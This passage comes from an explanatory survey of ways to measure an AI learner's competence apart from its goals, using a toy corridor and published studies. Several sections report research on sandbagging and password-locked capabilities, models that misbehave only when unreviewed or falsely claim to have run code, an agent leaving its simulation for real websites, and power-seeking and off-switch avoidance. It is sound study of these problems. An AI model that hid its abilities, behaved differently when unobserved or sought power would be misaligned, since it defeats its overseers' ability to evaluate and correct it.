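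These experiments are small, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in large environments. The observer must also be able to run other policies in the environment, so recordings of the learner are not enough. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so we cannot directly compare scores from tasks of different lengths.

Another limit that matters for misgeneralisation is that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where somebody measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different places. To judge a learner after a shift, an observer therefore has to recalculate the score in the new situation. The result shows whether some goal predicts the new behaviour, but not whether the learner had the same goal in training.

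### Subtracting what comes easily

Success at an easy goal is weak evidence of competence, so Shimi, who had earlier proposed the measure called focus, tried to correct directly for how easy a goal is. Shimi's *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* gives several numbers for each goal. One of them, the generalisation factor, is the share of situations in which the system reaches the goal, minus a term for how trivial the goal is. That term depends on how soon a random policy would probably reach the goal. The goal "be in any state at all", which gave every policy maximum focus, therefore gets a low generalisation factor.

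We can try a simpler version in the corridor, subtracting the chance that random movement reaches the goal cell within four moves.

| Learner and goal | Reaches the goal | Random movement reaches it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right, "be in cell 5" | 100% | 1% | 99 points |
| Seeks the coin, "be in cell 2" | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| Jammed, "be in cell 1" | 100% | 84% | 16 points |

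The correction gives the jammed learner a low score, but it scores a skilful learner with a nearby goal almost as low. Easy tasks leave little room to demonstrate skill, so a low score in this case means that the test was uninformative, and the observer should move the learner further from the goal.

Given enough time, a slow learner and a fast one both reach the goal and get the same generalisation factor. Shimi measures efficiency separately, dividing the steps the best policy would need by the steps the system took. A learner that rests between moves takes seven steps to reach cell 5 instead of four, so its efficiency is 57%. The efficiency score distinguishes weak but determined learners from strong ones, for any goal that both reach.

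John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that the formulas were arbitrary. Another number, which measures how well a goal explains behaviour, changes if we add a constant to all the values, even though the goal stays the same. He argued that if several formulas seem equally suitable but give different answers, we have only a proxy for the concept, and Shimi came to agree. Adding a constant does not change MEG, so it avoids that particular problem.

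Vanessa Kosoy's definition of agency, which Xu and Rivera describe, corrects for easy goals in a different way. For each goal, it takes the length of the shortest program that would do at least as well as the learner and subtracts the length of a description of the goal and the environment. The learner's score is the largest difference for any goal. An easy goal earns the learner nothing because a very short program can achieve it. A weak learner should also score lower than a strong one, because a shorter program can usually match it. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, since it depends on the shortest possible programs. In the corridor, any learner would score close to nothing, because "always go right" is about as short as "be in cell 5".

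### Measuring intelligence before inferring goals

In 2025, Jessica Taylor returned to the problem that universal intelligence can underrate agents that want something other than reward. For example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips may make few staples however intelligent it is. She suggested measuring an agent's intelligence by how well it tends to achieve things that are useful for almost any goal, such as control over energy. An observer could then compare equally intelligent agents and treat the remaining differences in their behaviour as differences in goals.

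To show how goals might emerge in this way, Taylor considers an agent that gives every state a value but receives no reward. Each state's value must equal the highest expected value of the next state that any action can achieve, and the agent must always choose an action that achieves it. Suppose an agent can go left or right from its starting point and can never leave the place it reaches. It may assign any values to the two destinations, but the value of the start must be the higher of the two. The freely chosen values behave like a goal, and they determine all the other values. Changing one of those other values on its own would break the rule and could make the agent waste effort.

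This condition is too weak to measure competence in the corridor. The learner can get from any cell to any other, so all five cells must have the same value. Every action is then acceptable, so all the learners pass, including the jammed one.

Her broader definition, which she offered as a rough one, avoids this defect but mixes skill with ambition. If two agents have the same large project, the more skilful one will probably gather more resources, so the definition can separate weak agents from strong ones. But an agent that skilfully pursues a small or short-lived goal may gather nothing. Taylor gives the example of an agent that wants to die as fast as possible, and notes that very impatient agents would also score low.

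## Measuring control and effects instead of success

Taylor's suggestion to look at generally useful things before inferring goals belongs to a family of measures that treat competence as control. A skilful agent, unlike a broken one, can bring about whichever of many outcomes it wants. An observer who could measure this control directly would not need to guess the agent's goal.

### Empowerment

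Empowerment is the amount of influence, in bits, that an agent's possible actions have over its future states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a general guide to behaviour. An agent that does not know what to do should move to where it could do many different things. They treat a sequence of actions as a message that the agent sends through the world to its own sensors. If A is a sequence of *n* actions and S is what the agent senses afterwards, its empowerment is

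max over p(A) of I(A; S),

where I(A; S), the mutual information, is how much S reveals about A on average, and the maximum covers every way of choosing the actions at random. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has an empowerment of zero. One that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable states has 1 bit.

If the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. On an open grid, an agent can reach 13 cells in two moves, which gives 3.70 bits. Klyubin and colleagues found that an immovable box lowers the empowerment of nearby cells because it blocks some routes, while a pushable box raises it because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. If the agent cannot sense the pushable box, the box does not change empowerment.

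In the corridor, a learner in cell 1 can reach three cells in two moves, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Empowerment is also 1.58 bits in cell 5, 2 bits in cells 2 and 4, and 2.32 bits in cell 3, from which the learner can reach all five cells. The learner that always goes right therefore has 1.58 bits after four flawless moves, the same as the learner jammed in cell 1. The random learner ends with 1.87 bits on average, because it sometimes wanders towards the middle. With four moves instead of two, empowerment is 2.32 bits in every cell.

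Empowerment fails this test because it scores the learner's position, not its policy. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explains that the measure considers how an agent could affect the world, and that the agent need not choose its actions in the way that achieves the maximum. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls this way of choosing actions "a device for scoring the state".

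The jammed learner's score therefore depends on where the fault is. If its wheels are locked, every command leaves it where it is and its empowerment is zero. If its wheels work but its policy always chooses "stay", as we have assumed, it has the same empowerment as any other learner in the same cell. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the connection between an agent's body and its environment.

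*Empowerment as a Task-Agnostic Measure of Domain Competence* (Edge, 2021), a doctoral thesis, starts from the difficulty of predicting how competent a person or a learning system can become in a given domain. Empowerment describes the range of outcomes open to the best possible policy, but a particular learner may fall far short of it, so empowerment is better suited to forecasting how competent a learner could become than to assessing how competent it is now.

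### The influence an agent actually uses

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, replace the best possible choice of actions with the agent's own choices. Their "effective empowerment" is the average, over the states the agent visits, of

I(action; later state | current state).

The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with smaller numbers more likely. The measure is high if knowing the agent's action helps predict that state.

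A learner that always takes the same action in the same state scores zero, because the state already determines its action. In the corridor, the jammed learner, the right-going learner and the coin-seeker all score zero, so the random learner ranks first.

The measure makes more sense for an agent that accepts goals. Suppose we put a learner in cell 3, give it one of the five cell goals at random, and leave the goal out of the state. Its first move then carries 1.52 bits of information about where it will be two moves later. For the random learner the figure is 0.61 bits, because the second random move blurs the effect of the first. Language models accept goals in their prompts, and Song and colleagues used varied prompts to produce varied behaviour. The method does not suit the CoinRun agent, which does not take instructions.

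Text adds another difficulty because many sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues convert each observation and action into a list of numbers, then train two scoring functions to distinguish the observation that actually came later from observations in other episodes. Both functions use the current observation, but only one also uses the action. The average difference between their scores estimates how much the action affects later observations. In text versions of small grids and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the researchers could calculate the correct value, the estimates had a rank correlation with it of 0.80 to 0.94.

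Weaker agents generally scored lower. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. Song and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3 and a Qwen2.5 model on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of its four domains, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with task reward. In the fourth, a shopping site, empowerment had no clear relationship with reward, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. With all domains pooled, the correlation was only 0.39.

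The exceptions matter more than the averages for a measure of competence. On the simulated Reddit, the Qwen model did badly at its tasks but had quite high empowerment, because in 40% of its episodes it left the simulation for real websites. Song and colleagues count this as a failure of the metric. Someone looking for competent misgeneralisation might disagree, because an agent that navigates well but goes to the wrong place should score high on competence.

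The other exception is harder to defend. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, three sizes of Qwen model had empowerment scores of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 on airline tasks, in the same order as their rewards. On retail tasks, where they passed only 3% to 7% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many different invalid commands, and each produced a different error message, which the method counted as influence. An observer with only the empowerment scores could not tell these invalid commands from the skilful detour on Reddit.

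Song and colleagues also removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, succeeded in 137 of 182 episodes. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The negative value is an artefact of the approximation. The agent received no reward for logging in, but doing so allowed it to do many other things.

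### Power-seeking as a sign of competence

Since access of this kind helps with so many goals, an observer might take the pursuit of it as a sign of skill. The formal argument comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start from attainable utility, the most of some goal that an agent could still achieve from its present state, and define the power of a state *s* as an average over possible reward functions R:

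power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the attainable utility for R, and γ is again the agent's discount rate. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent reaches a fork and cannot turn back. The left branch leads to one place where it can stay, and the right leads to two. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the reward on the left with one of those on the right makes right better. So right is better at least as often as left. If each of the three places is equally likely to have the highest reward, an agent that cares about the long run should go right two times out of three. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this argument. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid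 immediate death, because death leads to a single end state and survival leaves thousands of possibilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the theory from optimal to nearly optimal policies.

The argument is weak in the corridor, where a learner can always turn back. Turner and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the power of two states differs by at most 1 − γ if each can reach the other in one step. With γ at 0.99, the power of cell 1 or cell 5 differs from any other cell's by at most 0.04.

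Even where power varies, an action can lead to more power and still be wrong for most goals. In one of their examples, the action that leads to a state with power 3/4 rather than 2/3 is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

Turner and colleagues' definition also assumes an agent that can find the best policy for any goal. Some sequence of actions would lead any of us to buy a winning lottery ticket, but we do not have the power to win the lottery, because we don't know which sequence it is. They therefore also define power using the policy that an agent would follow for each goal. They describe an environment with five possible end states, two of which are extremely hard to find. If rewards are uniformly random between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. An agent that can find three of the end states has a power of 3/4, and one that can find all five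 has 5/6.

This version does rise with skill, but the observer has to know what the agent would do if it had other goals. A learner with one fixed policy scores the same as one that acts at random, for the reason all policies tied in the previous section.

### Are the two definitions of competence equivalent?

A forum comment gives two definitions of "competent". Under the first, an agent is competent if it earns a high reward under some reasonable reward function. This definition requires a restricted set of goals or a prior that favours some goals over others. Under the second, an agent is competent if it does things that are useful for many goals, such as not dying in a game. The commenter suggests that the two definitions may be equivalent. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so under some priors over goals the optimal policies do not seek power.

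Both definitions depend on the choice of prior, but they can disagree even under the same prior. In the corridor, suppose the five cell goals are equally likely. In cell 1, moving right is best for four of the five goals, so the jammed learner fails both tests. In cell 4, moving right is best only for "be in cell 5", while moving left is best for three goals, so the second definition counts against the right-going learner just as it is about to achieve its goal. Conversely, a learner that starts in cell 3 and moves between cells 3 and 4 stays where it has plenty of options, but earns at most half of the available reward for any cell.

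The definitions agree more when a mistake is irreversible. Nearly every goal in a video game requires the player to survive, so a player that keeps dying will do badly at nearly all of them. Langosco and colleagues relied on this when they counted dying as a capability failure in CoinRun. Early death is therefore fairly good evidence of incompetence, but survival is weak evidence of skill, because an overly cautious player can also survive.

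*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* similarly treats gaining power as a consequence of pursuing a goal, not the mark of it, because power helps with many goals and an agent may have only one.

### Filan's "consequential" learner

Filan objected that comparing agents with devices requires knowing the possible goals and how agents pursue them. He also did not find it obvious why anyone should care about the resulting number. Knowing only that a learner is probably an agent does not tell us whether its failure matters.

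He proposed asking whether a learner is "consequential" instead of whether it is competent. The observer puts the learner in an environment with other agents and calculates how much it changes the utility each of them can attain. The learner is consequential if this effect is large. Filan noted that the word is too close to "consequentialist" and would probably have to change.

The calculation comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, who wanted to stop agents from causing unintended damage. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives an agent a set of extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them. For an action *a* in state *s*, the penalty is

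Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the attainable utility for the *i*th extra goal after the action. The agent's reward is its ordinary reward minus a scaled version of this penalty. Breaking a vase, for example, affects every goal that involves the vase. Increases count as well as decreases, because otherwise an agent could avoid being switched off without incurring a penalty.

In five small grid worlds, a planning agent with this penalty achieved the best outcome every time. For instance, it did not trap a crate in a corner or disable its off-switch. The extra goals were random reward functions, and as few as five were enough. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces attainable utility with other scores and adjusts the penalty's strength during use, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

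Success with random goals supports Filan's main reason for preferring his proposal. The proposal still needs a set of goals, but he expected goals similar to the real ones to suffice, since whatever interferes with one often interferes with the other. He also expected it to degrade more gracefully if the assumptions were slightly wrong, because it does not compare likelihoods, so a wrong assumption cannot rule out the right answer. The reason to care about the result is also clearer. He hoped somebody could prove when learners tend to reduce other agents' attainable utility, in the style of the work on power-seeking, and perhaps relate the measure to the comparison of agents with devices.

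He added two caveats. An approximate set of goals would no longer be enough if somebody trained a system to do well on the measure, presumably because the system could exploit gaps in the approximation. The observer also needs a realistic model of how the other agents behave. A learner might leave the best policy unchanged but make it much harder to compute, and a calculation that assumed optimal agents would not detect the damage.

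Work on side effects includes some examples of this. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) considers unintended changes to what other agents know or believe. Suppose a household robot rearranges the kitchen cupboards. Someone who knew the new layout could cook as well as before, but the person who uses the kitchen no longer knows where to look, and is even worse off if they give up after checking one cupboard.

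Klassen and colleagues show that an existing method for avoiding physical side effects can also prevent some of these in certain cases. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) adds other agents' expected future reward to an agent's own, with a weight that makes the agent more selfish or more selfless. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines side effects by their effect on other agents' ability to act. All of this work aims to make agents behave better, so it does not test whether the size of an agent's effects reveals its skill.

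### A second agent in the corridor

We can test that in the corridor. Each learner starts in cell 1, makes its four moves and then stays where it is. We put a second agent in cell 3. This agent cannot enter the learner's cell or pass the learner, and we count how many of the five cell goals it can still achieve.

The result depends on what we compare the learner with, which Filan's outline doesn't specify. The table compares each learner first with an empty corridor and then with a learner that never moved from cell 1. In the second comparison, a goal that becomes possible also counts as a change, as in attainable utility preservation.

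| Learner | Final cell | Goals lost, compared with an empty corridor | Goals changed, compared with a learner that never moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Jammed in cell 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seeks the coin | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Moves at random, stopped in cell 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Moves at random, average | varies | 1.46 | 0.64 |

The averages leave out episodes in which the random learner ends in cell 3, where there would be no room for the second agent.

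Compared with an empty corridor, the right-going learner and the jammed learner each leave the second agent with one fewer goal it can reach. The random learner that happened to stop in cell 4 leaves it with two fewer, because it also blocks the way to cell 5. The random learner also has a larger effect on average than the right-going learner, which reliably reaches the end.

The second comparison does better. The jammed learner scores zero, and the two skilful learners have a larger average effect than the random one. But this is partly because four random moves seldom take a learner far from cell 1. If the random learner wandered until it was equally likely to be in any cell, its average effect would rise to 1.5, above the coin-seeker's.

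Filan's claim about graceful failure holds up better. Suppose the observer forgets the goal "be in cell 5". Compared with an empty corridor, the right-going learner then seems to block none of the second agent's four goals instead of one of five. This error is limited, and repeating the calculation does not magnify it. When we compared agents with devices, more observation did magnify the error from the same omission. A similar goal could also make up for the missing one. If the second agent wanted to be as far right as possible, the observer would notice that it could now get no further than cell 4.

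An observer could do without a list of goals by measuring the second agent's empowerment. In an empty corridor, its two-step empowerment in cell 3 is 2.32 bits. This falls to 2 bits if the learner is at either end and to 1.58 bits if the learner is in cell 2 or 4, so empowerment ranks the learners in the same order as the first comparison. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli object that empowerment is too sensitive to how we encode the actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) warns that the definition for one agent does not extend directly to several agents that interact. We avoided that difficulty here by keeping the learner still.

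An agent can affect others through clumsiness, however we measure the effect. A robot that spills paint needs no skill to interfere with every goal that involves a clean floor. A skilful agent with a modest goal may hardly affect anyone. The agent that followed the anti-expert through the sphere world clearly showed competent misgeneralisation, but its mistakes harmed only itself. Helpful learners can also have large effects, for example by opening a locked door, which increases what others can achieve. Filan's measure is therefore a reasonable way to decide which failures deserve attention first, but it cannot replace a measure of competence.

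Varying the start, as before, would make the measure depend on skill again. The skilful learners would block the same cell every time, while the jammed and random ones would not. The two groups would therefore differ more in how consistently they have the same effect on the second agent than in how much they affect it.

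## Testing what the learner can be trained or prompted to do

Most of the measures so far judge a learner as it stands, but an observer can also change the learner slightly and see what it does then. Shah and colleagues define a model as capable of a task in a particular setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there quickly compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning can mean finding a better prompt for a language model, or training a model further on a small amount of data, which is called fine-tuning. They call the definition provisional and hope others will improve on it.

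They define a goal as a capability that a model shows without tuning. If the right-going learner already reaches cell 5 every time, "be in cell 5" is one of its goals. The same behaviour may fit several goals.

Shah and colleagues set three conditions for goal misgeneralisation. In the new setting, the model has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, its behaviour does not fit that goal, and its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition by Langosco and colleagues, which compares agents with devices, has counterparts to the second and third conditions but not the first. Shah and colleagues added the first because, if a model could not pursue the intended goal at all, they would call that a capability failure.

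The two definitions can disagree about a learner that crosses the corridor perfectly but has no input showing where the coin is. Langosco and colleagues could count its failure as goal misgeneralisation, but Shah and colleagues would count it as a capability failure, because tuning cannot teach this learner to go straight to a coin that moves from one episode to the next. The failure would still be competent misgeneralisation in the broader sense, since the learner skilfully does something else.

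This definition uses the intended goal, although Filan wanted to measure competence without it. But the definition is based on how well an agent does after tuning, so the agent that followed the anti-expert would not be marked down for its low reward before tuning. Trainers also know what goal they intended, so they don't have to guess it.

### The monster gridworld and the misleading partner

One example from Shah and colleagues is a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

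One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always present, and was tested on episodes of 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after the first 25 steps, so the agent causes its own distribution shift by surviving. It then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, however, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step one.

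The 25-step agent probably meets the first condition. It can already collect apples, and the intended goal only requires it to prefer them when the monsters are gone. An observer could test this by fine-tuning the agent on 200-step episodes and measuring how soon it matched an agent trained from scratch. Shah and colleagues report no such test. Their 100-step result shows that training on longer episodes from the start prevents the failure, but it doesn't show how fast the 25-step agent would adapt.

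The agent with the misleading partner is a harder case. In training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode and the agent had to remember the order of the spheres, but at test the partner stayed. To achieve the intended goal alongside the anti-expert, the agent would have to notice the penalties, leave its partner and find the right order by trial and error. The agent received its past reward as an input, but it may never have learned to use it this way, because in training it could follow an expert instead of exploring.

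Whether this agent meets the first condition depends on how we read the definition. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as traversing the environment and imitating another agent. If these skills are enough, it qualifies. But they also write that the model "has to be capable of carrying out the intended goal", and nobody knows whether this agent is. To find out, someone would have to train it briefly with unreliable partners and see whether it learns faster than an untrained agent. Shah and colleagues mention a wider range of partners as a possible remedy, but report no experiment with it. If the agent learned no faster, their best-known example would not meet their own definition on this second reading, although it would still be a good example of an agent navigating skilfully to the wrong places.

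In both cases, they judged capability by eye. Their criterion for including an example was that the model "visibly retains" clear capabilities, and they recommend watching the videos. Sometimes that is enough. For example, they gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" and, once told, gave the answer 8, which shows without any tuning that it can add 6 and 2.

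They also required a "non-trivial" task on which the model's score is near-optimal. This excludes the agent with the flipped view, which is optimal only at something like staying where it is. It also excludes learners that have kept part of their skill, such as the one in the corridor that fumbles to the right and arrives in 13% of episodes. The requirement therefore keeps the clear cases and leaves out intermediate levels of competence, where a measure would be most useful.

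Shah and colleagues don't define "trivial", and near-optimality can be hard to establish too. The 25-step agent's behaviour falls between "always prefer shields" and the intended goal. An observer could choose relative values for apples and shields that make this behaviour look nearly optimal, but only after seeing it. Shah and colleagues compared the agent with other trained agents and a random one, not with the best possible score for a mixed goal.

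### Measuring the saving

Shah and colleagues specify quick tuning exactly for one toy system. In it, an assistant chooses flights by giving a weight to the price, the number of stops and flying at night, and tuning means changing these three weights. The assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because somebody can put all the weight on a high price, but it can't choose the journey with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for them. Even for this assistant, they call what quick tuning could achieve a "thorny question", and they allow direct changes to the weights only as a simplifying assumption.

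An observer could apply the definition to a trained network as follows. The observer chooses some tasks, including the intended one, and sets a score for each that counts as doing it well. They tune a copy of the learner on each task in the new setting and record how much data it needs to reach that score. They then do the same with a fresh learner with the same architecture and training algorithm, and report how much less data the trained learner needed.

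A measure of this kind already exists for language models. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models already trained on a large amount of text on something else. They then calculated how much data a model of the same size trained from scratch would need to reach the same loss (prediction error). They found that the earlier training in effect multiplied the fine-tuning data.

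The next table uses invented figures to show what an observer might find in the corridor. It gives the number of demonstrations each learner needs before it earns 90% of the maximum reward, with starts in every cell. One jammed learner still has the skill it had in training, but a small fault stops it from using that skill. The other jammed learner has lost the skill.

| Learner | "Be in cell 5" | Saving | "Go to the coin, wherever it is" | Saving |
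|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh learner | 300 | – | 1,000 | – |
| Always goes right | 0 | 100% | 200 | 80% |
| Jammed, skill intact | 15 | 95% | 250 | 75% |
| Jammed, skill lost | 285 | 5% | 950 | 5% |
| Seeks the coin | 60 | 80% | 0 | 100% |

A zero means that the learner already does the task without tuning, so the task counts as a goal in Shah and colleagues' sense. The learner that goes right has the wrong goal but an 80% saving on the intended task, as we would expect from goal misgeneralisation.

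The first jammed learner has almost the same saving, although it does nothing useful. The agent with the flipped view might also recover quickly if tuning taught it to turn the picture the right way up. A measure of competence should give both a low score as they stand. The saving can't separate the two kinds of failure by itself, because it measures the skill a learner has kept, whether or not the learner can use it in the new situation. The observer also has to look for a zero on some non-trivial task. A task can be called trivial if a fresh learner would master it almost at once, as with staying put.

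"Quickly" needs a threshold as well. The right-going learner is capable of going to the coin if "quickly" means a saving of at least half, but not if it means at least 90%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also uses thresholds. It defines capability by a model's probability of solving a task, and sets one threshold for tasks that are practically impossible and another for tasks that the model solves reliably, with uncertain tasks in between. Reporting the saving itself avoids a yes-or-no verdict, but the saving still depends on which score counts as doing the task well.

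The tasks are again a list of goals, so the test will miss any skill that none of them exercises. But leaving out a goal does less harm here than it did when we compared agents with devices. If we drop "be in cell 5" from the table, the figures for the coin don't change.

### Bringing out a skill or creating it

A more serious problem is that tuning might teach the skill it is meant to reveal. Researchers call it elicitation when prompting or light training brings out an ability a model already has. To check whether a method elicits abilities, they can deliberately hide one in a model and try to recover it.

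In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to reveal certain capabilities only when given a password, then tried to elicit them without it. According to their summary, fine-tuning worked best, putting examples in the prompt or writing the start of the model's answer worked moderately well, and activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity, did not work. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) likewise describes fine-tuning as a strong method that needs only a small number of correct demonstrations.

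These experiments are a fair check because the learner's performance with the password proves that it has the ability. They show that light training can bring out an ability that other training suppressed. A learner that misgeneralises hasn't been deliberately trained to suppress its abilities, so the results don't show how often light training would work as readily on it.

One way to rule out the possibility that tuning taught a model the skill being tested is to tune it on one subject and test it on another. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) did this in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, using a method that adjusts one coordinate of a model's internal activity towards its value in an honest reference. They fitted the adjustment on grade-school science questions, and it brought out hazardous knowledge that the model had been trained to withhold,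 which the school questions could hardly have supplied. In the corridor, an observer could show a jammed learner only how to get from cell 4 to cell 5, then start it in cell 1. If it crossed the whole corridor and a fresh learner given the same lesson did not, most of the skill must have been there already.

Another approach is to measure how much a model learns from the tuning data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that accuracy and the number of examples do not cleanly separate elicitation from teaching. An ability that is hidden and one that is absent can give the same score at the start, and both can improve with more data. Their alternative, excess description length, is

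sum over the training examples of [loss on the example before training on it − final loss on new examples].

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is the number of bits it takes to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. The sum is therefore the amount of information, in bits, that the model has absorbed from the data and can use on new examples. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an answer takes 1 bit to encode at first and 0.1 bits after 100 examples. If the loss stays at 1 bit for five examples and then drops to its final level, the model has absorbed 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 bits. If the loss falls steadily throughout, the total is about 45 bits.

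*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several families of language models and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit much of a model's best performance. A low total does not prove elicitation, because an easy task such as "always go right" also takes few bits to teach, so the observer still needs the fresh learner for comparison. The total also depends on the training algorithm, and Donoway and colleagues show that a model may absorb some bits early on just by learning the answer format.

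An observer can also train so few parameters that tuning can add little new to the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned version. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, which is still a tiny part of a large model.

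Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained only a small share of a model's parameters to look for hidden behaviour rather than hidden skill. They made five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a bad habit, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, which it showed only when its instructions implied that nobody would review the answer. Ten prompting attacks brought out the habit about equally often in both models, so prompting could not identify which model had it. The researchers then trained 5% of each model's parameters on examples that openly showed the habit. In all five pairs, the model that already had the habit then showed it more strongly than its partner. Training too many parameters removed this difference, and when too few were trained, neither model learned anything.

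Both models in a pair were capable of the habit, so the experiment detects an inclination more than an ability. It could still help an observer identify a behavioural goal by tuning a learner towards several candidates and seeing which one it takes up most easily. Kane and colleagues did something similar with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. An earlier search had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When they trained 5% of its parameters, the model reached 64% of its fully tuned score for the false claims and 0% for the other two behaviours. The researchers have not compared the method with alternatives in a realistic audit.

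### When tuning fails

If tuning succeeds quickly and a fresh learner takes much longer, that is good evidence of an existing skill, but failed tuning is much weaker evidence that the skill is absent. Someone who had tried only activation steering on the password-locked models would have concluded that the models lacked abilities that fine-tuning later brought out. Le and colleagues found one reason for such failures. Accuracy stayed at its suppressed level until the coordinate they were adjusting crossed a threshold, so an attempt that stopped just short would have seemed to have no effect. Past the threshold, their method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance across eleven models.

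Tuning by reward can fail for a different reason. If the coin is in cell 1 and the right-going learner starts there, its first move takes it to cell 2 and it never comes back. It earns nothing, and if it never varies its moves, it has nothing to learn from. A fresh learner that moves at random will often earn a point on its first move, so it would learn the task sooner. The saving would then be negative, even though the right-going learner moves through the corridor without a mistake. Demonstrations would avoid this problem, which is why the invented figures were counts of demonstrations.

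### What "trying" adds

The right-going learner fails to collect coins because it is doing something else. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin distinguish this kind of failure from inability. On their account, a model is able to do a task if, under some conditions, such as a particular prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. They use "trying" as shorthand for producing output that is best explained as directed at the task, without claiming that the model has intentions.

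They suggest a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. If it is, its output should change when the observer changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the observer changes something that doesn't. A model that is trying to add should give a new answer if 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, but not if "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model prompted to answer 57 to everything will get 23 + 34 right without trying to add, so its correct answer is no evidence of how well it can add.

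In the corridor, if the coin moves from cell 2 to cell 4, the right-going learner makes the same moves. By this test it isn't trying to reach the coin, so neither the point it earns passing through cell 2 nor its failure to stop there is evidence of whether it can find coins. The same test could show that the agent that followed the anti-expert has a skill. If it changes its route whenever the partner does, and ignores changes in the colours of the spheres, it is trying to follow the partner, and the observer can count how often it succeeds.

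Harding and Sharadin use the distinction to sort the effects of different kinds of prompting and training. Examples in a prompt can show a model which task to attempt, while an instruction to reason step by step makes the model more likely to succeed once it attempts the task. Training on human preferences, they argue, mostly changes what a model tries to do rather than what it is able to do. This comes close to separating goal from capability, but it depends on deciding what "best explains" an output. As with agents and devices, the answer can depend on which rival explanations an observer considers. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone may not settle the question and that it may be necessary to look inside the model.

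If a learner never tries the intended task, there are no cases in which to check the condition "if it tries, it succeeds", and a misgeneralised learner may never try it. Harding and Sharadin discuss a model trained so well that no prompt can get it to attempt hate speech. We would probably want to say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin also advise caution when a model tries a task on only a narrow range of inputs.

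Fine-tuning can get a learner to attempt a task it would not otherwise attempt. After a few demonstrations, the right-going learner may begin to respond to the coin, and the observer can then count how often it gets there. Harding and Sharadin hold, though, that fine-tuning produces a different model, so its successes are only indirect evidence about the original. That evidence is stronger when the tuning took very little computation compared with the original training.

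## Judging language-model agents

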